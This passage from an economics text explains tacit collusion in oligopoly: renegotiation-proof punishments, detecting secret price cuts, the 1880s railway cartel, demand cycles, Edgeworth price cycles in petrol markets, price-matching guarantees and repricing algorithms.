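Some product differentiation makes collusion easier than it is with identical products, where the threshold is 0.50. With more differentiation, firms earn so much in the one-round equilibrium that returning to it is a weak threat, and the threshold rises again.

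### Calling off the price war

All of these calculations assume that the firms will carry out the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, question this. Under grim trigger, the punishment for a price cut permanently lowers the profits of both the firm that cut its price and its rival. After the cut, both would gain by agreeing to return to the high price, and they probably will if they can talk. But a firm that expects such an agreement has no reason not to cut its price in the first place. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed the same objection in the same year.

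Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that is worse for both firms than another it could lead to. Grim trigger fails this test because both firms prefer the high price to the price war. To pass, a punishment must leave the innocent firm at least as well off as before, so that it has no reason to call the punishment off.

This is difficult when products are identical. Suppose firm 1 has cheated and, as punishment, must charge a high price and sell nothing while firm 2 serves the market. Firm 2 must earn at least its normal profit during the punishment. But firm 1 could undercut firm 2 and take that profit, so it will accept the punishment only if the normal profit it hopes to return to is larger. Firm 1's normal profit must therefore exceed firm 2's. By the same argument, if firm 2 cheats, its normal profit must exceed firm 1's.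 Both cannot be true, so if firms do not choose prices at random, they can sustain only zero profit.

Collusion can survive renegotiation if firms use random prices to punish cheating. With demand of 1 − p and no costs, suppose both firms normally charge 0.50 and each earns half of the monopoly profit. If firm 1 cheats, it has to charge more than 0.50 for a while. Firm 2 draws its price at random between about 0.05 and 0.50, with the odds set so that firm 1 could expect no more than 20 per cent of the monopoly profit at any price. Firm 2 earns 52 per cent on average, slightly more than its usual half, so it is willing to let the punishment continue. Farrell and Maskin find that patient firms can sustain the monopoly price in this way if each normally gets at least about 32 per cent of the profit, so renegotiation rules out very unequal divisions.

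Even the random prices become unnecessary if prices move in steps. Andersson and Wengström (2007) show in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* that the test then excludes no relevant equilibrium outcome. In the seven-price market, for example, both firms normally charge 3/6 and earn 4.5. If firm 1 cheats, it must charge 2/6 for one round while firm 2 charges 1/6. Firm 2 earns 5 in that round, more than usual. Firm 1 earns nothing, and if it disobeyed, it could earn at most 2.5, by matching the price of 1/6. It accepts the punishment to get back to 4.5, and the threat deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.78. Farrell and Maskin's contradiction disappears because firm 1 can no longer take nearly all of firm 2's profit by undercutting it slightly.

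Another reply is that renegotiation is costly. Andersson and Wengström (2011) prove in *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games* that with any cost of renegotiating, however small, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any collusive profit. An earlier analysis by Barbara McCutcheon had concluded that the cost must be substantial. If even a small cost is enough, laws against price-fixing can inadvertently help sustain collusion, because banning meetings makes it harder for firms to call off a price war as well as to prevent one.

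Forgiveness may also be hard to obtain because other players no longer trust a cheater. *Reneging and Renegotiation* describes a model in which players doubt any new promise from someone who has cheated once. This model allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach in some games, but less in others.

These replies seem to answer the objection for tacit collusion, particularly since firms that never talk cannot easily negotiate a truce. But not talking also makes it harder for firms to start colluding. Joseph Farrell, who returned to the objection in *Renegotiation in repeated oligopoly interaction* (2001), has since turned to this problem. In *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* (2023), he observes that repeated-game theory finds monopoly-price equilibria even in markets with very many firms, and that stricter tests such as renegotiation-proofness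 are one way to reduce these false predictions of collusion. He now suspects that the main obstacle to collusion is usually reaching a common understanding in the first place. Game theory explains little about this step, because the definition of an equilibrium assumes that each firm already knows what the others will do.

In Farrell's example, one firm starts a price war if anyone charges less than $100, and another does so if anyone charges less than $101. Both are patient and want high prices, but the first firm opens at $100, so the second starts a price war in the next round.

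## Secret price cuts and changing demand

The threat of a price war deters a firm from cutting its price only if its rivals would find out about the cut. A petrol station has to display its price, but a company that sells steel or rail freight can secretly offer one large customer a discount. Its rivals then notice only that their own sales have dropped, which also happens when demand is weak. These firms cannot collude fully, however patient they are, but they can collude partially if they accept an occasional price war. Changes in demand that every firm can see cause a different problem, because they alter how much a firm gains by cheating.

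### Detecting a secret discount

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms always want to collude and argued that the difficulty of policing an agreement limits them. A discount is hard to hide if many customers get it. If rivals hear of any one discount with probability p, they hear of at least one of n discounts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is 1 per cent, this probability is 63 per cent for 100 customers and almost 100 per cent for 1,000.

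A cheating firm will offer secret discounts only to a few large buyers, so Stigler predicted that collusion works better against small buyers. He also expected it to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, since everyone can see who bid what. He expected it to work badly in construction, where customers keep changing, because firms cannot tell whether a rival won a new customer by cheating.

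When customers do return, firms can watch for unusual shifts from one seller to another, but they have to separate cheating from chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler who suspects an unfair die. If the chance of losing each round is 30 per cent, a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50, but will lose 20 or more about one time in twelve. Losing 400 rounds out of 1,000 would almost never happen by chance. Firms can also get stronger evidence by waiting, but a cheating rival makes extra profit in the meantime.

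Stigler calculated how much business a cheating firm could take from its rivals before chance became an implausible explanation. Suppose ten firms of equal size share 100 customers, and 90 per cent of customers normally return to the same seller. A firm can then raise its total sales by nearly half without alarming any rival, by taking about 5 per cent of its normal sales from each of the other nine. If the nine rivals pool their records, the limit on this gain drops to about 29 per cent. The pooled records may be unreliable, however, because one of the firms supplying them may also be cheating.

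### Price wars without cheating

Stigler did not work out what firms should do when the evidence is ambiguous. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that firms may have to punish bad results even when they know nobody has cheated. Ellison teaches a simpler version from Jean Tirole's textbook, in which two firms compete on price.

The two firms have the same constant cost and sell the same product to one large customer. In each round, the customer orders nothing with probability α. Neither firm can see the other's price or sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether the customer ordered nothing or the rival undercut it.

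The firms cannot charge the monopoly price in every round, because if they kept to it even after a round without sales, a firm could cheat without consequences. Suppose they charge the monopoly price until one of them sells nothing, then both price at cost for T rounds, and then return to the monopoly price. Both know when a price war is due, because either neither has sold anything or one of them has taken the whole order by cheating.

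Let π be the firms' total profit from an order at the monopoly price, V the value to each firm of starting a collusive round, and W the value of starting a price war. A price war brings no profit for T rounds, so W = δ^T × V. In a collusive round, each firm earns π/2 if the customer orders, and otherwise a price war follows:

V = (1 − α)(π/2 + δV) + αδW.

Replacing W and solving for V gives

V = (1 − α)(π/2) / (1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)).

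Undercutting makes a difference only if the customer orders. The firm then earns π instead of π/2, but its rival sells nothing and a price war begins. Cheating therefore does not pay if π/2 ≤ δ(V − W). With the values of V and W from above, this becomes

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

Suppose the customer stays away one time in ten and δ is 0.9. If π is 100, a firm gains 50 by cheating. A price war of one round would cost it only 37, but one of two rounds would cost it 66. The table shows what happens with longer price wars:

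| Rounds of price war (T) | Left side of the condition | Average total profit, as a share of π |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Firms would cheat |
| 2 | 1.04 | 77% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 57% |
| For ever | 1.62 | 47% |

If the firms could see each other's prices, they would never need a price war and would earn 90 per cent of π on average, losing profit only in rounds without an order. Secrecy therefore costs them about a seventh of their profit. They do best with the shortest price war that deters cheating, because price wars happen even when no firm has cheated. With two-round price wars, they spend one round in six pricing at cost.

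Patience does less to sustain collusion when price cuts are secret than when prices are visible. Even the threat of a permanent price war deters cheating only if 2(1 − α)δ is at least 1, where α is the probability that the customer stays away and δ is the firms' discount factor. With a δ of 0.9, collusion fails if the customer stays away more than 44 per cent of the time. If the customer stays away at least half the time, no amount of patience is enough, because a price war would probably start soon even without cheating.

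When a price war begins in this equilibrium, both firms know that the customer didn't order and that neither firm cheated. Both would gain by skipping the war, but Farrell and Maskin's work on renegotiation implies that firms that expected to skip it would have no reason not to cheat.

### Telling a price war from a collapse

In Green and Porter's model, firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model. They see the market price, which also depends on random demand, but not each other's output. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. They then produce the larger Cournot quantities for a fixed time before restricting output again.

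A firm in this model can produce slightly more than its collusive output and probably not trigger a price war, since the extra output makes one only slightly more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from a small increase in output exactly equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. Porter showed in a companion paper that firms do best by producing somewhat more than the monopoly quantity even in normal times. They give up some profit, but cheating becomes less tempting, so they need fewer or shorter price wars.

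In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars keep a cartel together. Economists had usually interpreted a sharp drop in prices followed by a recovery as a cartel falling apart and starting again. Some concluded that competition authorities could leave such markets alone because collusion was already failing. Green and Porter rejected this conclusion on the basis of their model.

The price pattern alone may not distinguish a price war of Green and Porter's kind from a collapse of collusion, so an investigator has to look at what happened before prices fell. The price war follows a random drop in demand, lasts a limited time and ends without new negotiations. A collapse follows actual cheating or a lasting change, such as the entry of a new firm, and high prices may never return.

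Green and Porter also stress that their model fits only some industries. Demand and costs must be stable over time, and firms must observe a common but unreliable signal, such as the market price. The firms must also be unable to punish one suspect alone. If sales data suggest who cheated, the firms can avoid a price war by shifting customers from the suspect to the others. Ellison explains that this punishes the suspect while keeping total profit high.

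### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought their model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s, when a legal cartel called the Joint Executive Committee set the rates for carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Its consultant, Albert Fink, announced the official rate each week and, according to Ellison (2022), employed people to count the railway cars leaving Chicago. The railways therefore knew each other's quantities but not any discounts their rivals gave, which is closer to Stigler's description than to Green and Porter's model.

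Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886. For each week, he had the tonnage shipped, the official rate, press reports of price wars, and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which carried grain more cheaply. The official rate varied between 12.5 and 40 cents per hundred pounds.

Porter estimated one equation for shippers' demand and another for the railways' pricing. The opening of the lakes took customers from the railways but, he assumed, did not directly change how they set their rates. A switch between collusion and a price war changed the rates but not how much shippers wanted to send at a given rate. He could estimate both equations because of these separate influences. He first identified price wars from the press reports, then inferred them statistically from rates and tonnage.

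When Porter used press reports to identify price wars, he found that rates were about 46 per cent higher during collusion than during price wars. When he inferred the price wars instead, the difference was 72 per cent, with average rates of about 28 cents during collusion and 16 or 17 cents during price wars. The second method fitted the rates much better and put about 28 per cent of the weeks in price wars. Porter rejected the explanation that changes in costs and demand alone had moved the rates.

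Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, uses these estimates to judge how close the cartel came to the monopoly price. If the railways priced at cost during price wars, the cartel's rates, 72 per cent higher, included a margin of 42 per cent of the price. A monopolist's margin, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Porter estimated the elasticity at about 0.8, and multiplying 0.42 by 0.8 gives 0.34. A value of 1 would mean monopoly pricing, and 1/3 would mean Cournot competition among three equal firms. But an elasticity below 1 is puzzling, because the cartel could then have raised its rates, carried less grain and earned more.

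The puzzle disappeared when Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, allowed unusual demand in one week to carry over into the next. The estimated elasticity rose to 1.8, and the measure of collusion to 0.85, close to monopoly pricing. Ellison also allowed collusion and price wars to persist from week to week. Collusion continued into the next week about 97 per cent of the time, and price wars about 93 per cent, so collusion lasted about 38 weeks on average and price wars about 14.

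Ellison then tested what set off the price wars. They were somewhat more likely after one railway had gained an unusually large market share or demand had been unexpectedly low. But the statistical evidence was weak, and the added risk of a price war was too small to deter cheating. Ellison also found signs that railways did give secret discounts, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Fink may have been too slow to punish, or he may have used a signal that the study missed. There were only about ten price wars, so it is hard to tell. The data strongly support two distinct phases of pricing, but give much less support to Green and Porter's explanation of why pricing switched between them.

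Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, looked outside the cartel for the cause of its price wars. They treated the price of grain for future delivery in New York as a forecast and compared it with the price buyers later paid. Errors in these forecasts helped explain when the cartel became unstable, while unusual market shares did not. This fits the idea that unexpected changes in demand, rather than evidence that a particular railway had cheated, started the price wars.

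### Booms and slumps that everyone can see

When firms can all see that demand has changed, they don't need to suspect each other of cheating, but a boom still makes cheating more tempting. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner analysed this problem in 1986. Bagwell and Wolinsky present the 1986 argument with two firms that have no costs and buyers who will pay up to 1 per unit. In each round, demand is randomly high or low, independently of earlier rounds, and the firms see it before they set their prices.

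Suppose buyers want 2 units in a boom and 1 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. If the firms always charge 1, each earns 1 in a boom and 0.5 in a slump. A firm that undercuts slightly doubles its profit for that round, so it gains 1 in a boom but only 0.5 in a slump. It then loses an average of 0.75 in each later round, which is worth 0.92 today if δ is 0.55. This loss is the same in both cases because today's demand does not affect future demand, so it deters cheating in a slump but not in a boom.

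The firms can still collude if they charge a lower price, p, in booms. Cheating in a boom then gains a firm p, and costs it an average of (p + 0.5)/2 in each later round. They can sustain p if

p ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (p + 0.5)/2.

With δ = 0.55, the highest such price is 0.79. The firms charge 1 in slumps and 0.79 in booms, so prices are lower when demand is higher. They are still colluding in booms, at a price low enough to keep both from cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner called this a price war during a boom, although neither firm is punishing the other.

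In this example, firms charge less in booms only if δ is between 0.50 and 0.57. More patient firms can charge 1 in every round, so the effect should be rare in markets where a few firms see each other's prices daily. It may also be hard to recognise. Ellison points out that if the monopoly price rises in a boom, firms may charge less than the monopoly price and still charge more than in the slump.

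Rotemberg and Saloner's result also depends on demand being unpredictable. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington studied predictable cycles in 1991 and found that collusive prices are higher when demand is rising. Suppose the same buyers want 1 unit, then 2, then 3, then 2, and then the cycle starts again. With a δ of 0.55, two firms can sustain these prices:

| Demand | 1 | 2, rising | 3 | 2, falling |
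|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest collusive price | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

At any given price, a firm gains the same amount by cheating in either round with a demand of 2. But it has more to lose when demand is rising, because it would give up its share of the coming peak, than when demand is falling and a slump comes next. The price is lowest at the peak, where the gain from cheating is largest and demand is about to fall.

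The railway cartel faced a predictable fall in demand every spring, when the ice melted and ships returned to the Great Lakes. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the approaching return of the ships helps to explain the cartel's rate cuts in winter. Transport rates followed a similar seasonal pattern in 1878 and 1879, before the cartel data begin, so the cuts alone are not evidence of Haltiwanger and Harrington's effect. Mariuzzo and Walsh therefore compared margins at the same level of current demand, and found that they were higher when demand was about to grow than when it was about to shrink. Ellison had found little sign of the lower prices during booms that Rotemberg and Saloner predicted.

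### Faster reactions and more information

Firms that can see each other's prices collude more easily when they can react faster. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that faster reactions can make collusion harder when firms see only a noisy market price. In their model, two firms sell the same product and can adjust their output very often. As the time between adjustments shrinks to zero, the most they can earn from collusion falls to the Cournot level.

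A rough calculation with Cournot's two spring owners shows why. In the units of the seven-price market, each owner earns 4.5 a month by colluding and 4 in the Cournot equilibrium. An owner who overproduces for a month gains about 0.56 over colluding. Suppose overproducing lowers that month's average price by one standard deviation of its usual random variation, and the owners start a price war if the average price is more than two standard deviations below normal.

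If the owners check the average price once a month, an honest pair starts a price war 2.3 per cent of the time. Cheating raises the chance to 15.9 per cent. A price war has to cost each owner about 4.1 to deter cheating, since an additional 13.6 per cent risk of losing 4.1 cancels the 0.56 gained by cheating. Because price wars are rare, they cost honest owners only about 0.09 a month on average, much less than the 0.5 they gain by colluding.

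Now suppose the owners check the price and can change their output every day. A single day's price varies much more than a monthly average, so a day of cheating raises the chance of a price war only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. The gain from cheating for one day is also smaller, so a price war costing only about 1.6 is enough to deter it. But the owners risk a false alarm 30 times a month, and price wars cost them about 1.1 a month on average, so collusion is no longer worthwhile. A stricter test would cause fewer false alarms, but a day of cheating would then barely affect the risk of a price war, so the punishment would have to be far harsher.

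The owners also cannot solve the problem by judging the monthly average price while still adjusting their output daily. An owner who saw high prices in the first three weeks could safely overproduce in the last week.

More information about rivals can also make collusion harder. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky studied cartels in which each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others'. Suppose two such firms each earn 12 at home in a boom and 4 in a slump, and booms and slumps are equally likely in every round. Either firm can invade the other's market and take its profit for one round, but both then price at cost forever, and each loses an average of 8 per round.

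If both firms can see demand in both markets, a firm that wants to cheat will wait for a boom in its rival's market and take 12. Deterring this requires 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, or a δ of at least 0.6. If each firm can see demand only in its own market, an invader can expect to take only 8, and a δ of 0.5 is enough. Firms with a δ between 0.5 and 0.6 can therefore collude fully only if they keep their current demand secret from each other. As Stigler argued, pooled sales records help firms detect cheating, but they can also help a firm choose when to cheat if they reveal its rival's current demand.

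## When firms take turns and answer each other's prices

In the repeated games described so far, firms choose their prices at the same time in every round. A petrol station manager more often looks at the price across the road, changes the sign and then leaves it alone for a while, which gives the other station time to respond. In Maskin and Tirole's model of this kind of pricing, patient firms always earn a profit, even though nobody remembers or punishes past behaviour.

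### The model

Firm 1 sets its price in odd-numbered rounds and firm 2 in even-numbered rounds, and each price lasts for two rounds. Each firm uses a Markov strategy, which may depend only on facts that still affect its profit, here the rival's current price. A firm with such a strategy responds to a rival's price of 3/6 the same way whether the rival has charged it for years or a price war ended yesterday. Grim trigger is not a Markov strategy, because a firm that uses it must remember whether either firm has ever cut its price. Two Markov strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm could do better by replying differently to any price its rival might be charging.

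For the market with seven prices, Maskin and Tirole give two such equilibria. In each, both firms follow the same rule:

| Rival's current price | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the steady equilibrium | 3/6 | 1/6 or 3/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Reply in the cycling equilibrium | 0 or 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |

### A price that stays put

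In the steady equilibrium, both firms charge the monopoly price of 3/6 and earn 4.5 per round. If one of them cuts to 2/6, the other replies with 1/6. The first firm can then go back to 3/6, and its rival follows a round later. In units of 1/36, the firm that cut earns:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it stays at 3/6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| If it cuts to 2/6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

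With a discount factor of δ, staying is worth 4.5/(1 − δ), and cutting is worth 8 + δ³ × 4.5/(1 − δ). The firm therefore stays if 4.5(1 + δ + δ²) ≥ 8, or when δ is at least about 0.51. By cutting, a very patient firm would give up about 13.5 to gain 8.

The rival cuts to 1/6 because this wins back the whole market, so it would do so even without wanting to punish. Once the price is 1/6, each firm would like the other to return to 3/6 first, since the one that stays low serves everyone in the meantime. Each firm chooses at random between matching 1/6 and going back up. Very patient firms match with a probability of 43 per cent, which makes the two choices equally profitable. A probability that balances the two choices exists only if δ is at least 0.56, so the full equilibrium requires slightly more patience than the comparison above.

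This equilibrium formalizes an idea that Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, and separately Paul Sweezy, proposed in 1939: a firm expects its rivals to follow a price cut but not a price rise. The demand it faces then has a kink at the current price, because a rise loses many customers and a cut wins few. In Maskin and Tirole's version, the rival responds to a cut with a deeper one, so prices can get stuck. Even if falling costs lowered the monopoly price from 3/6 to 2/6, both firms might stay at 3/6 for fear of starting a price war.

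### A price that falls and jumps back

In the cycling equilibrium, the firms undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches zero. Eventually one of them raises its price to 5/6, and the undercutting starts again. Suppose firm A is the one that raises its price while firm B is still at zero:

| Round | Move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A raises its price to 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
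| 2 | B charges 4/6 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | A cuts to 3/6 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | B cuts to 2/6 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | A cuts to 1/6 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | B cuts to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over these rounds A earns 14 and B earns 16, and B gets its first profit a round earlier. Both firms want the price to go back up, but each would rather let the other raise it. If one firm were certain to go first, the other would always wait, so each chooses at random whether to raise its price. When the firms are very patient, a firm that finds its rival at zero jumps to 5/6 with 70 per cent probability and otherwise stays at zero. A cycle lasts 6.4 rounds on average, and the firms together earn about 4.7 per round, or 52 per cent of the monopoly profit. No buyer ever pays 5/6, because the rival is always cheaper by the time anyone buys.

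A firm in this equilibrium has good reason to cut from 3/6 to 2/6. If it matched its rival at 3/6, it would earn 4.5 now, but the rival would charge 2/6 in the next round anyway. By cutting first, it earns 8. Maskin and Tirole describe mistrust as "a self-justifying attitude" because a firm that expects to be undercut will undercut, which confirms its rival's expectation of the same.

### Why profit cannot disappear

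Patient firms that set prices simultaneously can be stuck at zero profit forever, since neither gains by raising its price alone. When firms take turns, a firm earning zero profit loses nothing by raising its price. The rival could then make a profit just by matching the higher price. Any reply that earns the rival a profit must be a price above cost, which the first firm can then match or undercut. The rival could prevent this by threatening to keep its price at cost whatever happens, but it would not want to carry out the threat.

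Maskin and Tirole calculate that when firms are very patient and price steps are small, any price the market settles at must bring at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit. A price above the monopoly level must bring at least two thirds. Otherwise a firm could cut to the monopoly price, take the whole profit for one round and return to the old price two rounds later. The firm gives up at most its half share of the old profit for three rounds, so the cut pays if the total profit at the old price is below two thirds of the monopoly profit. With demand of 1 − p and no costs, the price can settle anywhere between about 0.17 and 0.79.

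If the price keeps cycling, at least one firm earns an average of at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit. If both firms follow the same rule, each earns this much, so together they earn at least about half. The proof uses a simple strategy that guarantees this profit. In one case, a firm can raise its price just above the monopoly level, wait for its rival's reply, and then charge just under the monopoly price. It then earns nearly the whole monopoly profit in one round out of four.

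Only one of the equilibria in which both firms follow the same rule survives if firms can renegotiate. In all the others, the firms earn less than the full monopoly profit, so both would gain by switching to this one. With demand of 1 − p and small price steps, both firms charge 0.50 in this equilibrium. A firm cuts its price to 0.07 if its rival charges between 0.07 and 0.50, and returns to 0.50 if its rival charges 0.07 or less. Serving the whole market at 0.07 brings a quarter of the monopoly profit, and a firm that retaliates earns this for two rounds. It would earn the same total by returning to 0.50 at once, with nothing in the first round and half the monopoly profit in the second. Retaliation therefore costs the firm nothing, unlike the permanent price war of grim trigger.

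In the same equilibrium, prices adjust differently to rising and falling demand. If the monopoly price drops, both firms move to the new price at once, since the first to cut loses no customers. If the monopoly price rises a little, the first firm to respond cuts its price to win the larger market, and the price goes up only after a brief price war. Rotemberg and Saloner also predict lower prices in booms, but in their model firms lower the price together to remove the temptation to cheat.

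### Fixed turns and short memories

Real firms do not have to take turns, so Maskin and Tirole extend the model to let each firm choose whether to set a price, which then lasts for two rounds, or stay out of the market for a round. If both firms move at the same time and have no memory, each earns almost nothing. A firm can sit out one round to start alternating moves, which is far more profitable, so the firms end up taking turns by choice. The result also holds if each price lasts for a random length of time. But it depends on firms being committed to their prices, since a firm that could respond to every change instantly would never leave its rival a round in which to profit from a cut.

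The assumption of short memory is harder to defend. Firms keep records, and a manager may well treat a rival that started the last price war differently from one that did not. Maskin and Tirole reply that in the usual repeated games, a firm pays attention to past prices only because other firms do. With Markov strategies, a firm cuts its price to regain customers, which is how business people tend to describe their own behaviour. Their approach also has fewer equilibria, and collusion no longer unravels when firms know which round is the last. If a finite game is long enough, prices stay well above cost. These advantages do not show that firms actually forget, and if firms remember, grim trigger and many other strategies become possible again.

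Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, used a computer to search for equilibria in markets more realistic than two identical firms selling identical goods, and found that cycles also occur with moderately different products, with mild capacity limits and with three firms. Tight capacity limits made cycles less likely, contrary to Edgeworth's original explanation. With three firms, the price sometimes took longer to recover, because one firm would raise its price and the others would not follow.

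Noel also found an equilibrium in which the same firm always raises its price first. The follower then earns 50 per cent more than the leader. The leader accepts this because it knows the follower will never go first.

### Petrol price cycles

Most evidence of Edgeworth cycles comes from petrol stations, which display their prices and can change them cheaply. Noel reports that when a Toronto station raised its price in 2001, the increase averaged 13 per cent and sometimes reached 25 per cent, and other stations responded almost immediately. Prices then fell by less than 2 per cent every twelve hours. In a later study of Toronto, *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, Noel (2007) tested the theory's predictions of how stations behave at each stage of a cycle and found that the theory fitted the data better than competing explanations.

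The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, or ACCC, tracks cycles in the country's five largest cities. Their average lengths in 2025 were:

| City | Brisbane | Melbourne | Sydney | Adelaide | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in weeks | 6.5 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

According to the ACCC, these cycles are caused by retailers' pricing decisions, not changes in wholesale prices. Diesel prices do not cycle, and neither do petrol prices in Canberra, Hobart or Darwin. After the conflict in the Middle East began in late February 2026, the cycles mostly stopped in every large city except Perth. The ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) still described a regular Wednesday peak there in July.

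The shape of the cycles only partly matches the model. In Perth, the average price rises in a day and falls for six. In Sydney, it takes about two weeks to rise, perhaps because stations do not all raise their prices at once. Perth's cycle also looks too regular. Five consecutive cycles in May and June 2026 lasted exactly seven days each, whereas in Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium nobody can predict when the price will jump. This regularity could arise because one firm always leads, as in Noel's simulations, or because the retailers have an understanding that prices go up on Wednesdays.

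Western Australia, where Perth is, also allows a more direct test of the theory, because a law there makes all stations set their prices at the same time and keep them for 24 hours. The cycles continued under the law. Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, concluded that Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium describes prices well both before and after the law took effect. De Roos and Katayama (2010) concluded instead that the law rules out Maskin and Tirole's model. The published version of their paper, *Gasoline Price Cycles Under Discrete Time Pricing*, more cautiously finds that the model has limited relevance, because firms change their prices almost every day instead of taking turns.

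The second view seems more accurate. With simultaneous moves, yesterday's prices no longer affect today's profits, so firms with Markov strategies would have no reason to respond to them and would price near cost every day. Stations in Perth must be responding to past prices for some other reason. Prices can therefore look like an Edgeworth cycle even where the model's assumptions fail.

*Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-based Pricing and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* covers 19 Canadian cities over 574 weeks and finds cycles in more than 40 per cent of the sample, more often where small firms have a larger presence. In *Edgeworth Cycles Revisited*, Doyle, Muehlegger and Samphantharak (2010) studied daily prices in 115 American cities and found that cycles were much less likely in the most and the least concentrated markets, and more likely where there were many independent stations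 with convenience stores.

It is less clear whether drivers pay more where prices cycle. Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2023), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, had research assistants look at nearly 70,000 three-month price records from individual stations and mark those with cycles. In Western Australia, the average margin over the wholesale price was 11.9 Australian cents a litre with cycles and 9.5 without. In New South Wales, margins were also higher with cycles, but by less. In Germany, they were about half a euro cent lower. Several common statistical methods for detecting cycles wrongly showed higher margins with cycles in Germany, because they mistook large irregular price movements for cycles. Differences in how researchers defined a cycle may therefore partly explain why earlier studies disagreed.

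In theory, firms whose prices cycle can earn more or less than firms whose prices hold steady. When products are identical and price steps are small, patient firms that follow the same cycling rule earn at least half of the monopoly profit between them. Firms with a steady price could be earning all of it, or almost nothing if they price as they would in a single round. Cycles do not prove collusion. Authorities have uncovered price-fixing in some markets with cycles, but Holt and colleagues see Maskin and Tirole's cycle as competition between firms that think ahead. Some cycles may have nothing to do with undercutting. German fuel prices fall each day from about six in the morning and rise after eight in the evening. This fixed timetable is better explained by stations charging different prices to different kinds of customers than by stations waiting a random time for a rival to raise its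 price first.

### Price-matching guarantees

A firm can also make its response automatic by promising customers that it will match any lower price. This promise can remove the reason to undercut, even though it sounds like tough competition. Suppose both firms in the seven-price market charge 3/6 and offer such a guarantee. If one cuts to 2/6, the other's customers claim the lower price and stay with it. The firm that cut then earns 4 instead of 4.5, so it loses by cutting even in a single round.

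If both firms offer price-matching guarantees and every buyer uses them, charging the monopoly price of 3/6 weakly dominates every other price. If the rival charges less, the firm automatically matches that price and keeps half the market. If the rival charges more, its own guarantee lowers its price to 3/6, so both firms sell at the monopoly price. The firms need neither patience nor memory, because customers enforce the high price by reporting every cut.

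Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer objected in 1999 that the argument fails if claiming the guarantee is a nuisance. If more than one in eight of the higher-priced firm's customers go to the cheaper shop instead of claiming it, cutting the price from 3/6 to 2/6 is profitable again. With very small price steps, a slight cut loses almost nothing per sale, so it is profitable if any customers switch at all.

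Laboratory experiments support the argument when claiming a guarantee is free and automatic. Subhasish Dugar, and separately Enrique Fatas and Juan Mañez, found in 2007 that guarantees brought prices close to the collusive level. Their effect in real shops is less clear. A shop may offer a guarantee to attract people who compare prices while charging everyone else more, or because its prices are already low, and neither motive requires less competition between shops.

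### Unequal repricing speed

Online sellers use software to change their prices automatically, so they can respond to rivals without promising customers anything. Some sellers reprice every hour and others once a week. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that this difference alone can raise prices.

The two-firm logit market with a quality of 2, a cost of 1 and a μ of 0.25 illustrates how. Suppose that firm S can change its price only once a week, while firm F's software responds almost at once with whatever price is most profitable for F. When S raises its price, F gains customers and raises its own price too, though by less. S therefore loses fewer customers than it would if F's price were fixed, and so it goes higher:

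| | Price of S | Price of F | Profit of S | Profit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| F responds to S at once | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.237 | 0.294 |

Both firms earn more, and the fast one gains more than its rival. It also charges less, so it looks like the more competitive seller to shoppers, even though its quick responses allow the rival to charge more. Neither firm punishes the other or gives up any profit to keep prices high. The fast firm is only making its best reply, so a ban on agreements between firms would not change the outcome.

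This works only if the products differ. In the seven-price market, F would undercut S at any price above 1/6 and leave S with nothing, so S would charge 1/6, the same as in a single round. Speed then helps only if F can commit its software to matching prices instead of undercutting them. Such a commitment works like a price-matching guarantee.

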